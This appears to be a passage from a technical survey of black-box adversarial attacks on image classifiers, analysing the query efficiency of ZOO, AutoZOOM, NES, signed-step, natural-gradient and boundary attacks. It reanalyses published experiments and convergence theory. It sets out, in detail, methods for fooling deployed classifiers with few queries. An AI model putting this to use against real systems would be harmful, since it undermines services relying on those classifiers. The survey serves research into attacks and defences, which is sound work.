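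The step size is one possible explanation for the gap. Tu and colleagues ran both attacks with Adam at the same initial step size of 0.002. With 256 queries, ZOO moves 128 numbers by about 0.002 each, while AutoZOOM updates all 3,072 numbers 128 times. AutoZOOM's updates are much noisier, but they add up to far more movement. If the gradient stays constant, every two queries let ZOO lower the loss by about the step size times the average size of the gradient's entries, and AutoZOOM by about the step size times the length of the whole gradient. The second quantity is at least √d′ times the first, or 55 times on the ImageNet grid. This rough calculation suggests that a larger step size might have let ZOO close part of the gap.

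Ma and Huang's other condition, which gives what they call directionally aligned perturbations, lets the length of v vary but requires (G · v)² to be the same for every draw. Every probe therefore measures a slope of the same size, and no query is used on a direction nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The average squared error is no lower than for uniform directions, but the estimate is more accurate along the coordinates with the largest slopes, which helps when a few coordinates dominate.

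However, checking the condition requires G, which the attacker is trying to find. Ma and Huang substitute an estimate of the gradient, and report faster convergence and higher final accuracy than existing methods when fine-tuning a language model, OPT-1.3b, on a sentiment classification task with their scheme. An image attack has less to gain, because with a few dozen queries the estimate is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, and image gradients do not seem to be dominated by a few coordinates. Ilyas and colleagues examined the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using raw pixels, wavelets and principal components as coordinates, and found no significant concentration in any of them. They ruled out compressive sensing, a family of methods for recovering sparse signals from few measurements, for the same reason.

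### Why query counts grow with the dimension

Suppose the gradient G changes at a rate of at most L, and the attacker takes a step of the best length along some direction. The loss is then guaranteed to fall by at least ‖G‖²/(2L) times the squared cosine of the angle between that direction and the gradient. The squared cosine is 1 for the true gradient and averages 1/d for a random direction in d dimensions, so an attacker using one random direction per step should expect to need about d times as many steps.

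The same reasoning gives the guaranteed progress per query. With q = 1, half the queries go to the unperturbed image, so sharing each of those queries among several directions helps. On the 3,072-number grid, the guaranteed progress per query is 1.6 times as high with four directions as with one, and 1.9 times as high with 55, which is about the best number of directions. Beyond that, the overlaps between directions outweigh the benefit of sharing. These figures assume a well-chosen step length for each q, which no attacker can guarantee.

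Formal results on convergence contain the same factor of d. Most of them concern convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no local minimum other than the global one. Let R be the distance from the starting point to the minimum and ε the excess loss the attacker will accept. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to LR²/ε. Nesterov and Spokoiny showed that random directions reach the same accuracy with a number of function values proportional to d · LR²/ε (recounted in Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, 2026). They used Gaussian directions and a different argument. Averaging the loss over random shifts of the image gives a slightly blurred loss, whose gradient is exactly what the random estimate equals on average. The estimate is noisy, with a squared length about d times that of the gradient.

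These are the best known rates for convex losses and the limits on what any method could achieve, with constant factors omitted. M is the steepest slope of a loss that may have kinks.

| Type of convex loss | Queries that return gradients | Queries that return exact values | Lower limit for exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | √(LR²/ε) | d · √(LR²/ε) | d · min{d, √(LR²/ε)} |
| Possibly kinked | M²R²/ε² | d · M²R²/ε² | the same at moderate accuracy, apart from a logarithmic factor |

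The row for smooth losses refers to accelerated methods, which add a form of momentum. For losses with kinks, Nesterov and Spokoiny's analysis of function differences gave a bound that scales with d² instead of d. Shamir later removed the extra factor of d by using symmetric differences.

A classifier's loss is not convex, so an attacker has to rely on weaker guarantees. Ghadimi and Lan analysed smooth losses observed with noise. *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-Order Methods via Exponentially-Shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (Wang, Chakraborty and Shanbhag, 2026) summarizes Ghadimi and Lan's query count as the larger of dε⁻¹ and dσ²ε⁻², where σ² measures the noise. If a classifier always returns the same scores for the same image, there is no noise and the count is dε⁻¹. For losses that are not convex, the guarantee is only that the method reaches a point where the gradient is small, which need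 not be an adversarial example.

Tu and colleagues motivate the decoder by citing an error of order √(d/T) after T iterations in d dimensions. This rate suits noisy or kinked losses better than smooth, exact ones, but it also makes the number of iterations needed for a given error proportional to d. Reducing the dimension from 268,203 to 3,072 should then cut the number of iterations by a factor of 87, provided the slopes available to the attacker stay as large.

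For years it was unclear whether a better method could avoid the factor of d. Duchi and colleagues had proved that a linear dependence on the dimension is unavoidable when each pair of values comes from a randomly drawn loss function. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that this proof does not apply to exact values of one fixed function, which a consistent classifier provides. An exact value at a well-chosen point can depend on every coordinate, and the attacker can combine several such values.

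Two proofs from 2026 settle much of the question for convex losses. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers losses that may have kinks. Earlier lower bounds for randomized methods with exact values were too low by a factor of d, and the new bound matches the best known methods apart from logarithmic factors. *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower bound for smooth losses. It holds even if the method can choose its queries adaptively, submit points of unlimited precision and use unlimited computation.

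The limit contains min{d, …} because an attacker facing a purely quadratic loss could instead determine all the loss's coefficients from (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 values and then calculate the minimum without further queries. This would take about 4.7 million queries in 3,072 dimensions and 36 billion in 268,203, which is too many for attacks on images.

Dorn and colleagues also show that a method needs at least 5d/16 queries if it succeeds at least two thirds of the time on every smooth convex loss, with ε no larger than LR²/32. That is about 84,000 queries in the full image space of Inception-v3 and 960 on the small grid. Actual attacks can use far fewer than 84,000. In one of Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, natural evolution strategies (NES), an attack that averages Gaussian directions in the full image space, used an average of 1,735 queries when it succeeded.

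There is no contradiction, because the limit applies to the hardest loss in the class and to a method that must get close to the minimum. An untargeted attacker can stop as soon as any wrong label has the highest score, which may happen long before the loss nears its minimum. The real loss may also vary mainly along a small number of directions. Gasnikov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for why fine-tuning language models from function values alone works in around a billion dimensions. In either case, the theory explains why the dimension matters but is a poor predictor of how many queries a particular attack will use.

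The factor of d also depends on where the solution lies. If the attacker knows a limit R₁ on the sum of the absolute changes to all the coordinates, a method described by Gasnikov and colleagues needs only about √d · √(LR₁²/ε) values, apart from logarithmic factors. It still draws its directions uniformly and differs only in how it processes the results. The method would help with perturbations confined to a few pixels, but if the solution changes all the coordinates by similar amounts, R₁ is about √d times as large as R and the advantage disappears.

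### When uniform sampling is the best choice

Ilyas and colleagues ask which estimate points most nearly along the gradient G, given a fixed number of measured slopes. Each slope gives one linear equation for G, such as u₁ · G = s₁, where s₁ is the slope measured along the direction u₁. With fewer equations than dimensions, the system has infinitely many solutions. Least squares selects the shortest, which is the projection of G onto the space spanned by the measured directions.

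NES instead adds up the slope-weighted directions, as AutoZOOM does, without correcting for their overlaps. Since those overlaps are small, the two results should be close, and Ilyas and colleagues turn this into a theorem. With probability at least 1 − p, switching from NES to least squares raises the estimate's inner product with the gradient by no more than an amount of order

√( (q/d) · log³(q/p) ) · ‖G‖².

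They describe the bound as non-vacuous, but for realistic numbers it is too loose to tell us much. For q = 100 directions in d = 300,000 dimensions, they calculate a maximum difference of 1.25‖G‖². The inner products being compared average (q/d)‖G‖², or about 0.0003‖G‖², so the bound is some 3,750 times larger than they are.

The conclusion is still right, because the cosine calculation shows that an attacker would gain almost nothing by switching to least squares. The squared cosine averages q/d for least squares. For Gaussian directions summed as in NES, it averages at least q/(d + q + 1), which is about 0.03% lower for those 100 directions. For 50 uniform directions on AutoZOOM's smaller grid, the average is at most 1.6% lower than for least squares.

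Ilyas and colleagues then argue that least squares is optimal, which would make NES close to optimal too. They prove that least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator when the measurements contain Gaussian noise, and they apply this result to the case with as many measurements as dimensions. For the case that matters to attackers, with far fewer measurements, they cite an earlier result that the shortest solution has the smallest variance of all the estimators that reproduce the measured slopes exactly.

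Both results assume nothing is known about the gradient G beforehand. If every direction is equally likely at the start, then even after the measurements, the part of G perpendicular to the measured directions is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. The best guess for that part is therefore zero, which is what least squares gives. With any knowledge of how gradients usually look, zero may no longer be the best guess. Ilyas and colleagues name two sources of such knowledge, the similarity between neighbouring pixels' slopes and between successive gradients.

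Suppose the three-pixel image that illustrated the decoder has the true gradient (3, 4, 0), and the attacker has measured only the first pixel's slope, 3. Least squares estimates the gradient as (3, 0, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the true gradient. An attacker who expects the first two pixels, which are neighbours, to have similar slopes might instead guess (3, 3, 0), which has a cosine of 0.99 and requires no further queries. But if the true gradient is (3, −4, 0), that guess has a cosine of −0.14 and points the wrong way, while the least-squares estimate still has a cosine of 0.6.

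## What AutoZOOM's authors measured

When Tu and colleagues ran ZOO and AutoZOOM on ImageNet photographs, ZOO needed more than 150 times as many queries as AutoZOOM to find its first adversarial examples. The way the two attacks choose directions gives little reason to expect such a large gap. On average, a slope measured along one random coordinate, as in ZOO, is as informative about the gradient as a slope measured along one uniform direction, as in AutoZOOM.

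### The set-up

Tu and colleagues compared four attacks. Two were versions of AutoZOOM, one for each of its decoders: bilinear resizing (AutoZOOM-BiLIN) and the autoencoder (AutoZOOM-AE). The other two were ordinary ZOO and ZOO+AE, a variant that changes single numbers in the autoencoder's small grid. On each dataset, all four attacks searched a grid of the same size, used Adam and followed the same rule for adjusting λ.

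The main tests were targeted attacks on undefended networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Tu and colleagues attacked each image nine times, once for every wrong label. On ImageNet, they attacked 50 photographs that Inception-v3 labels correctly, with randomly chosen target labels. They allowed ZOO 20,000 iterations per photograph, or 5.12 million queries, and AutoZOOM 100,000 iterations, or 200,000 queries at q = 1. They mainly measured the average number of queries needed to reach the first success.

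Tu and colleagues' description of the two smaller tests does not quite match the results. They report using 50 images per dataset, which makes 450 attacks, but success rates such as 99.44% and 99.89% cannot come from 450 attacks. They are exactly what 895 and 899 successes out of 900 would give. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was trained on 9,900 of the 10,000 test images, with the rest left for the attacks, which also points to a sample of 100. The paper states a limit of 1,000 iterations, or 2,000 queries at q = 1, but some of AutoZOOM's averages are higher, so at least some runs must have been longer.

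### Queries to the first success

The table gives the average number of queries to the initial success in the targeted attacks.

| Dataset | Initial λ | ZOO | ZOO+AE | AutoZOOM-BiLIN | AutoZOOM-AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 35,738 | 34,094 | 2,466 | 2,428 |
| MNIST | 1 | 16,533 | 15,066 | 880 | 730 |
| MNIST | 10 | 13,325 | 12,102 | 612 | 510 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 25,538 | 19,671 | 2,049 | 1,524 |
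| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 11,663 | 5,793 | 813 | 332 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10,015 | 4,893 | 624 | 259 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 2,226,405 | 1,588,920 | 14,229 | 13,525 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, every attack succeeded at least 97% of the time. On ImageNet, both versions of AutoZOOM succeeded on all 50 photographs, ZOO+AE on 92% and ZOO on 76%. ZOO's average number of queries to first success presumably covers only the 38 photographs on which it succeeded. Counting the 12 failures at the full query budget would raise that average from 2.2 million to 2.9 million.

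Tu and colleagues summarize these results as a reduction of at least 93% on all three datasets, although the reduction for AutoZOOM-BiLIN on CIFAR-10 with λ starting at 0.1 is 92%. They measure every reduction against ZOO with the smallest initial λ, where ZOO needs the most queries, and this makes most of the other reductions look larger than they would at matching values of λ. On MNIST with λ starting at 10, for example, they report a 98.3% reduction for AutoZOOM-BiLIN, but the reduction is 95.4% compared with ZOO at the same λ. With matching values of λ, AutoZOOM-BiLIN needed 12 to 22 times fewer queries than ZOO on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 156 times fewer on ImageNet.

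Untargeted attacks took far fewer queries than targeted ones. On ImageNet, AutoZOOM-BiLIN succeeded on every photograph with an average of 1,695 queries, while ZOO needed 271,628 and succeeded on 94%. On MNIST, AutoZOOM averaged 99 queries and ZOO averaged 7,857. On CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM averaged 86 queries, or 43 steps, and ZOO averaged 3,958.

### Distortion

With either decoder, AutoZOOM's first adversarial examples in the targeted ImageNet attacks were on average about three times as distorted as ZOO's. The ratio was about 1.3 in the untargeted ImageNet attacks, between 1.1 and 2.2 on CIFAR-10, and at most 1.3 on MNIST.

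Tu and colleagues report distortion per pixel, which appears to mean the L2 distance divided by the number of coordinates. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, 2019) seem to have read it that way, since they list AutoZOOM-AE's total distortion on ImageNet as 26.74. That figure fits an image of 256 × 256 pixels. At Inception-v3's 299 × 299, the total would be 36.5 for AutoZOOM-AE, 33.8 for AutoZOOM-BiLIN and 11.4 for ZOO. A distance of 36.5, spread evenly over the image, changes every coordinate by about 18 brightness levels out of 255. These totals are measured at the first success, before the attack starts reducing the distortion. For comparison, Chen and colleagues finished their attack on the bagel with a distance of 3.4.

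Random drift probably explains much of the difference. An average ImageNet attack with AutoZOOM-BiLIN takes about 7,100 steps before it first succeeds. Each step moves every number in the small grid by roughly 0.002, in a direction only slightly better than chance. A number that moves up or down by 0.002 at random 7,100 times typically ends up about 0.17 from where it started. ZOO moves each number far less often, and in a direction it has measured.

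To compare the attacks at equal distortion, Tu and colleagues also counted the queries each one needed to get below a fixed distortion threshold. The averages for targeted attacks on ImageNet hardly changed, at 15,064 queries for AutoZOOM-BiLIN and 2,296,294 for ZOO. But the threshold was lenient, at almost five times ZOO's average distortion at its first success, so we can learn little from this comparison about how quickly AutoZOOM produces inconspicuous changes.

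The untargeted ImageNet test is more informative because its distortion threshold was four times stricter. To get below it, AutoZOOM-BiLIN needed 4,639 queries on average and ZOO needed 334,902, or 72 times as many. At the first success, ZOO had needed 160 times as many. In the untargeted MNIST test, the ratio fell from 80 at the first success to 18 at the threshold. AutoZOOM still needs many fewer queries at equal distortion, but counting only to the first success exaggerates the difference.

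The starting value of λ involves a similar trade-off. On MNIST, raising it from 1 to 10 cut AutoZOOM-BiLIN's average queries to the first success from 880 to 612, but raised the average needed to get below the distortion threshold from 2,320 to 4,729. ZOO's averages fell from 16,533 to 13,325 for the first success and rose from 31,322 to 41,302 for the threshold. An attacker would therefore choose 10 to get any adversarial example quickly and 1 to keep the change inconspicuous.

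### What the parts of the attack contribute

Tu and colleagues tested the second stage's extra directions on ImageNet, using the autoencoder. Raising q above 1 lowered the attack's final distortion, but the improvement levelled off at q = 4. This fits the earlier calculation of guaranteed progress per query, in which four directions give most of the benefit of sharing one query for the current image among several probes.

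They also ran AutoZOOM without a decoder, searching the full image space. On ImageNet, this attack did not succeed within its budget of 200,000 queries. They reported that dimension reduction saved at least 95% of queries, although using 13,525 queries instead of 200,000 saves 93%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, searching the autoencoder's smaller grid saved roughly 35% to 40% of queries.

On the small datasets, reducing the dimension saved about the same percentage of queries on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, and much less than the 75% and 94% that would be saved if queries grew in proportion to the dimension. This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for dimension reduction. The number of coordinates is therefore a poor guide to the benefit, as one would expect if the benefit also depends on how much of the gradient the smaller space retains.

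Random directions can work in the full image space on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues' targeted NES attacks on another ImageNet network, ResNet-50, succeeded 98.7% of the time with an average of 20,614 queries. AutoZOOM's settings, such as using a single direction per step, may have contributed as much to the failure on ImageNet as the number of dimensions did.

On ImageNet, the attack needed only 5% fewer queries with the autoencoder than with bilinear resizing. On MNIST, the autoencoder saved between 2% and 17%. It helped much more on CIFAR-10, where it saved 26% with λ starting at 0.1 and almost 60% at the two higher starting values. CIFAR-10 was also the dataset where the autoencoder had trained on nearly all of the test set.

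Even on CIFAR-10, the autoencoder did not always keep its advantage when attacks also had to get below the distortion threshold. With λ starting at 10, AutoZOOM-AE took an average of 991 queries to do so and AutoZOOM-BiLIN took 835. Tu and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's average is higher because it includes some difficult examples whose distortion the resizer cannot reduce enough. The autoencoder did get below the threshold in slightly more attacks, about one extra in every 75, but those extra attacks would have to take around 12,000 queries each to explain the whole difference.

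ZOO benefited more than AutoZOOM from the autoencoder on ImageNet. ZOO+AE used 29% fewer queries than ZOO and succeeded on eight more photographs, though its distortion at the first success was about four times as high. It still needed more than a hundred times as many queries as AutoZOOM-AE. Most of AutoZOOM's reduction in queries must therefore come from how it measures slopes and turns them into steps.

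### Where the saving comes from

On ImageNet, ZOO took about 8,700 steps to its first success and AutoZOOM-BiLIN about 7,100, calculated by dividing each attack's average queries by its queries per step. The two attacks took almost the same number of steps, but each AutoZOOM step used 2 queries instead of 256. This raises the question of how a step based on one random direction can achieve as much as a step based on 128 accurately measured slopes.

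The difference in total movement described earlier is probably the reason. Adam moves each updated number by about 0.002 whether the gradient estimate is good or bad, and AutoZOOM updates far more numbers per query than ZOO does. Many of AutoZOOM's moves are in the wrong direction, but it moves so many numbers that even a slight majority of correct moves adds up to substantial progress.

The size of this effect can be estimated. The estimate is an inference from the published settings, not a result that Tu and colleagues report, and it rests on three assumptions:

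- The gradient stays constant during the attack.
- Each updated number moves by exactly the step size, in the direction given by the sign of its estimated slope.
- The true slopes across the grid follow a bell curve centred on zero.

With two queries, ZOO measures one slope and moves one number in the right direction, while AutoZOOM moves 3,072 numbers. On average, about 1,550 of these move in the right direction and 1,522 in the wrong one, a surplus of 28. The 'right' moves are also more common among numbers with steep slopes, because those slopes have more influence on the measured difference. Allowing for this, AutoZOOM's step lowers the loss as much as moving about 44 numbers of average slope in the right direction, compared with one for ZOO.

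In general, this ratio is √(2d′/π), so AutoZOOM's advantage should grow with the square root of the grid's size. Adam behaves like a pure sign rule only on its first step. Once its running averages have settled, it takes larger steps when the slope along a probe is steep, and the same assumptions give a ratio of √(πd′/2), or about 70 to 1 on the ImageNet grid. This is consistent with the earlier minimum of 55, which doesn't depend on how the slopes are distributed.

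The table compares both estimates with the targeted results for AutoZOOM-BiLIN when λ starts at 10.

| Dataset | d′ | ZOO's steps | AutoZOOM's steps | Estimate, sign steps | Estimate, settled Adam | Measured ratio of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 196 | 52 | 306 | 11 | 18 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 192 | 39 | 312 | 11 | 17 | 16 |
| ImageNet | 3,072 | 8,697 | 7,114 | 44 | 70 | 156 |

Given how crude the calculation is, its estimates agree well with the measured ratios for targeted attacks on the small datasets. They fail for untargeted attacks on those datasets, where the measured ratios were 80 and 46. Those attacks were very short, about 31 steps for ZOO on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10, but that alone doesn't explain the discrepancy. On ImageNet, the estimates differ from the measured ratios by a factor of two to four.

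Outdated averages may account for part of the remainder on ImageNet. ZOO keeps separate running averages for each number and updates them only when it measures that number again. It measures about two thirds of the numbers at every step on the small grids, but on the ImageNet grid it returns to a given number only once every 24 steps on average. An average over the last ten slopes there covers about 240 steps, during which the gradient may have changed considerably. Chen and colleagues blamed outdated averages for ZOO's slow progress in reducing distortion after its first success, so they reset Adam at that point.

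The rule for adjusting λ may also have put ZOO at a disadvantage, because the interval between adjustments is set in steps rather than queries. On ImageNet, AutoZOOM makes 2,000 queries before each tenfold increase in λ, while ZOO makes 256,000. On CIFAR-10 the interval is 100 steps, and ZOO first succeeded after an average of 100 steps when λ started at 0.1, compared with 39 when it started at 10. At the lower setting, ZOO probably made some of its queries only because λ had not yet increased.

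If the step size matters this much, an attack that changes one coordinate at a time should do well with larger steps. Guo and colleagues' attack, SimBA, is a rough test of this idea. It adds 0.2, a hundred times AutoZOOM's usual step, to a random coordinate of the image and keeps the change if the target label's score rises. Otherwise it tries subtracting 0.2. It never uses the same coordinate twice. Against ResNet-50, SimBA reached the target label for all 1,000 test images without reducing the dimension. It averaged 7,899 queries, fewer than AutoZOOM needed against Inception-v3.

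SimBA's result shows that an attack can change single coordinates without needing millions of queries, but it doesn't isolate the effect of step size. SimBA also discards changes that don't help, and Guo and colleagues found Inception-v3 noticeably harder to attack than ResNet-50 in their untargeted tests. *ZO-AdaMM* (2019) compares several update rules on Inception-v3, including coordinate descent and sign steps, and reports that a method with adaptive momentum, similar to Adam, reduced the attack loss fastest. This also suggests that the update rule matters, but testing the explanation directly would require running both ZOO and AutoZOOM at a range of step sizes.

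### Limits of the comparison

With 50 ImageNet photographs, the gap between ZOO and AutoZOOM is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences are uncertain. Success on all 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The autoencoder averaged 5% fewer queries than bilinear resizing, but that could easily be because long attacks on a few difficult photographs raised the average for bilinear resizing. Guo and colleagues found a similar skew in their own untargeted attacks, where SimBA's mean was 1,665 queries and its median was 944. They consider the median more representative.

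The autoencoder's ImageNet results may also be inflated, because it was trained on other photographs from the ten classes in the test. Bilinear resizing has no such advantage, but its average also depends on which ten classes were drawn.

All the baselines are versions of ZOO. Tu and colleagues did not compare AutoZOOM with NES, which they describe as independent, parallel work. They suggest that their dimension reduction could make NES more efficient, but did not test this. Their experiments therefore show a large improvement over ZOO, but not whether AutoZOOM needs fewer queries than other attacks that use random directions.

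ZOO may not have performed at its best on the small datasets either. Chen and colleagues ran it on those datasets with a step size of 0.01, five times the value Tu and colleagues used for both attacks. If steps five times as large reach the first success in a fifth as many steps, the original setting would have cut ZOO's queries on MNIST from 13,325 to about 2,700. Larger steps might have helped AutoZOOM too, although its noisier moves would then have added distortion more quickly.

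## Other attacks that sample without prior knowledge

Several other attacks choose their directions uniformly at random, as AutoZOOM does. Most of them search the full image space without a decoder. Some need all the classifier's scores, while others need only the top score or the predicted label.

### NES

The best known of these attacks uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimizing a function without its gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) applied it to image classifiers in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Ilyas and Engstrom also wrote *Prior Convictions* with Mądry.

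The attacker fills a vector u with independent Gaussian numbers, one for each coordinate of the image, and submits both x + βu and x − βu. With q such pairs, the gradient estimate is

g = { [f(x + βu₁) − f(x − βu₁)]u₁ + … + [f(x + βu_q) − f(x − βu_q)]u_q } / (2βq),

where f is the probability of the target class. Gaussian and uniform directions are almost interchangeable in so many dimensions, so NES samples in nearly the same way as AutoZOOM without a decoder. The main difference is that NES uses symmetric differences, at two queries per direction. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate, or 25 pairs. One-sided differences would measure 49 directions with the same 50 queries.

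With 25 directions in the full image space, the estimate typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient. NES then moves every coordinate up or down by 0.01, using only the sign of its estimated slope. It adds momentum from earlier steps and clips the result so that no coordinate is more than 0.05 from its original value. If the slopes follow a bell curve, one such step without momentum achieves about 1% as much as a step with every sign correct.

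In the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images on Inception-v3, each with a random target label. The L-infinity limit was 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels out of 255. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. They estimated that it needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO, but they did not run ZOO themselves, partly because ZOO measures distortion differently. Tu and colleagues later reported an average of 2.2 million queries for ZOO, which roughly fits that estimate.

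If the classifier returns only its top label and that label's score, the original image gives no score for the target class, so the attack has to change. Ilyas and colleagues start instead from a photograph of the target class. The attack alternates between pulling the image into a smaller box around the original, as long as the target label stays on top, and using NES to raise the target class's score so that the box can shrink again. The box's radius starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.05. This attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 images, with a median of 49,624 queries.

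An attacker who sees only the label needs a substitute for the score. Ilyas and colleagues add slight random noise to 50 copies of the image and count how many still get the target label. The count is 50 for an image well inside the target class and lower for one near the edge. Each substitute score takes 50 queries, so one gradient estimate takes 2,500. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of about 2.7 million queries. That is 54 times the median when the attacker sees the top score, close to the factor of 50 that the noisy copies add.

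### Signed steps

ZO-signSGD also moves each coordinate by a fixed amount according to the sign of its estimated slope, but it uses one-sided differences. *ZO-AdaMM* treats the NES attack as a version of ZO-signSGD with clipping, and reports that both ended with either a high attack loss or a large distortion. A signed step has the same length however small the slopes are, so the search keeps jumping around the best point. This is a drawback for an attack that minimizes distortion, but it matters much less inside a fixed ball, where the attack can stop at the first success.

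*A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020) compares four update rules on five ImageNet images. Ordinary projected steps, which preserve the slopes' magnitudes, usually found an adversarial example first, while adaptive momentum produced the least distortion. Five images are too few for a firm ranking, but the distortion result is consistent with AutoZOOM's use of Adam to reduce distortion.

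In *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, Wang (2022) ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries.

| Network | NES, average queries | NES, failures | ZO-signSGD, average queries | ZO-signSGD, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,763 | 13.2% | 927 | 10.6% |
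| ResNet-50 | 1,335 | 8.7% | 887 | 7.8% |
| VGG-16 | 918 | 6.5% | 687 | 2.2% |

NES used between 1.3 and 1.9 times as many queries as ZO-signSGD. Since both attacks take signed steps, the difference probably comes from their probes or their settings. One-sided differences measure almost twice as many directions as two-sided differences for the same number of queries, which should make each step about 1.4 times as effective.

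*Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces ZoAR, a method that reduces the random variation in the estimate. On an MNIST network, with the update rule from *ZO-AdaMM*, ZoAR reached its first success in about a sixth as many iterations as the ordinary estimator. The gain was smaller with an update rule that already reduced the variation.

### Natural gradients

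Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent*, changed the step instead. Their attack measures 40 uniform directions in the full image space with one-sided differences, so each step takes 41 queries. From the same answers it calculates two estimates: g, the gradient of the attack loss, and s, the gradient of the correct label's log score. It uses s to approximate the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the classifier's probabilities respond to a small change in each direction:

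F ≈ ssᵀ + γI, with γ = 0.01.

The attack then moves along F⁻¹g instead of g. For Inception-v3 the matrix has about 72 billion entries, but the attacker doesn't have to construct it, because multiplying by F⁻¹ divides the part of g along s by ‖s‖² + γ and the rest by γ.

This correction adds no information about unmeasured directions, because g and s are both sums of the same 40 vectors. When the correct label's score accounts for most of the change in the loss, g and s are nearly parallel, and the correction mainly changes the length of the step. The attack then takes shorter steps where the score changes more steeply.

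In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, the natural-gradient attack succeeded 97% of the time with an average of 582 queries, compared with 94.6% and 1,325 for NES. The averages cover only successful attacks. The natural-gradient attack averaged 131 queries on CIFAR-10 and 523 on MNIST, while NES averaged 417 and 1,243. The L-infinity limit on ImageNet was 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, four times the limit in the original NES experiment.

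Much of the improvement may come from the step rule. When Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker true gradients on ImageNet, the natural-gradient method needed 2.20 steps on average and ordinary projected gradient descent needed 5.62, a ratio of 2.6. This is slightly more than the ratio of 2.3 between NES and the natural-gradient attack in the black-box test, where one-sided probing should also have helped.

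Results for the same baseline can vary widely between papers. In the same comparison, Zhao and colleagues report an average of 16,800 queries for ZOO on Inception-v3, whereas Tu and colleagues needed 271,628 for untargeted ZOO attacks on that network.

### Why NES works in the full image space

NES works in the full image space of Inception-v3, where AutoZOOM without its decoder did not succeed within 200,000 queries. Neither paper tests why, but the published settings make some explanations more likely than others.

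The different distortion measures alone cannot explain the failure. AutoZOOM's initial success counts no matter how distorted the image is, so NES had the stricter task.

The number of directions per step and the optimizer do not seem to explain it either. AutoZOOM measures one direction per step and NES measures 25, but AutoZOOM takes 25 times as many steps for the same number of queries. If the gradient stays constant, AutoZOOM's optimizer, Adam, moves the image about 0.002 along the gradient in each two-query step once its averages have settled. A signed NES step moves it about 0.04 in 50 queries. Per query, that is 0.001 for AutoZOOM and 0.0008 for NES, not counting NES's momentum.

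NES and AutoZOOM differ in how much random movement they allow. Over 11,550 queries, random steps would move a typical coordinate about 0.15 from its starting value in either attack, but NES clips the change at 0.05. AutoZOOM restrains the drift only through the distortion term in its loss, which matters less as λ rises. Without restraint, the drift after 200,000 queries would be about 0.6, more than half the range from black to white. The image would then be mostly noise, and earlier slopes would be of little use in choosing the next step.

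AutoZOOM's probes may also have been too short. In the full image space, β = 1/d changes each pixel value by about 7 × 10⁻⁹, compared with about 0.001 for NES. Software that stores images as 32-bit numbers cannot represent such a small change to most pixel values, so much of the probe would be lost to rounding. On AutoZOOM's small grid, the changes are about ten times larger than in the full space, so more of each probe would be kept. This explanation depends on the precision that Tu and colleagues' code used.

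Either explanation would make the failure a result of AutoZOOM's settings rather than of the number of dimensions. The decoder's saving of at least 93% is therefore a saving within AutoZOOM. AutoZOOM-BiLIN averaged 14,229 queries to its first success, with an L2 distortion of about 34. NES took a median of 11,550 queries, and its limit of 0.05 per coordinate keeps the L2 distortion below 26. Averages tend to exceed medians in these attacks, so the query counts are probably similar, with no sign that AutoZOOM's smaller search space saves queries compared with a well-tuned attack on the full image.

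### Walking along the boundary

Small changes to an image alter its label only near the edge of a class, so label-only attacks operate mostly near the boundary between adversarial and non-adversarial images. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that is already adversarial and gradually brings it closer to the original. The starting image is random noise for an untargeted attack and a photograph of the target class for a targeted one.

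Each iteration has three parts:

1. The attacker draws a Gaussian vector, scales it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original, and adjusts it so that the image moves sideways without getting closer.
2. If the new image is still adversarial, the attacker moves it slightly towards the original.
3. The attacker keeps the result if it is still adversarial and otherwise returns to the previous image.

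The attack adjusts both step lengths as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of those steps should leave the image adversarial. A much lower share means the boundary curves within the step, so the attack shortens the step. The attack also shortens the step towards the original when too many of those steps fail, and it stops when that step's length is close to zero.

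On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used an average of about 1.2 million queries per image across 20 images. It never estimates a gradient, and it discards any information about the boundary from failed steps. Far fewer queries can be enough to produce a change that is hard to see. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat, but the classifier still returned "dalmatian".

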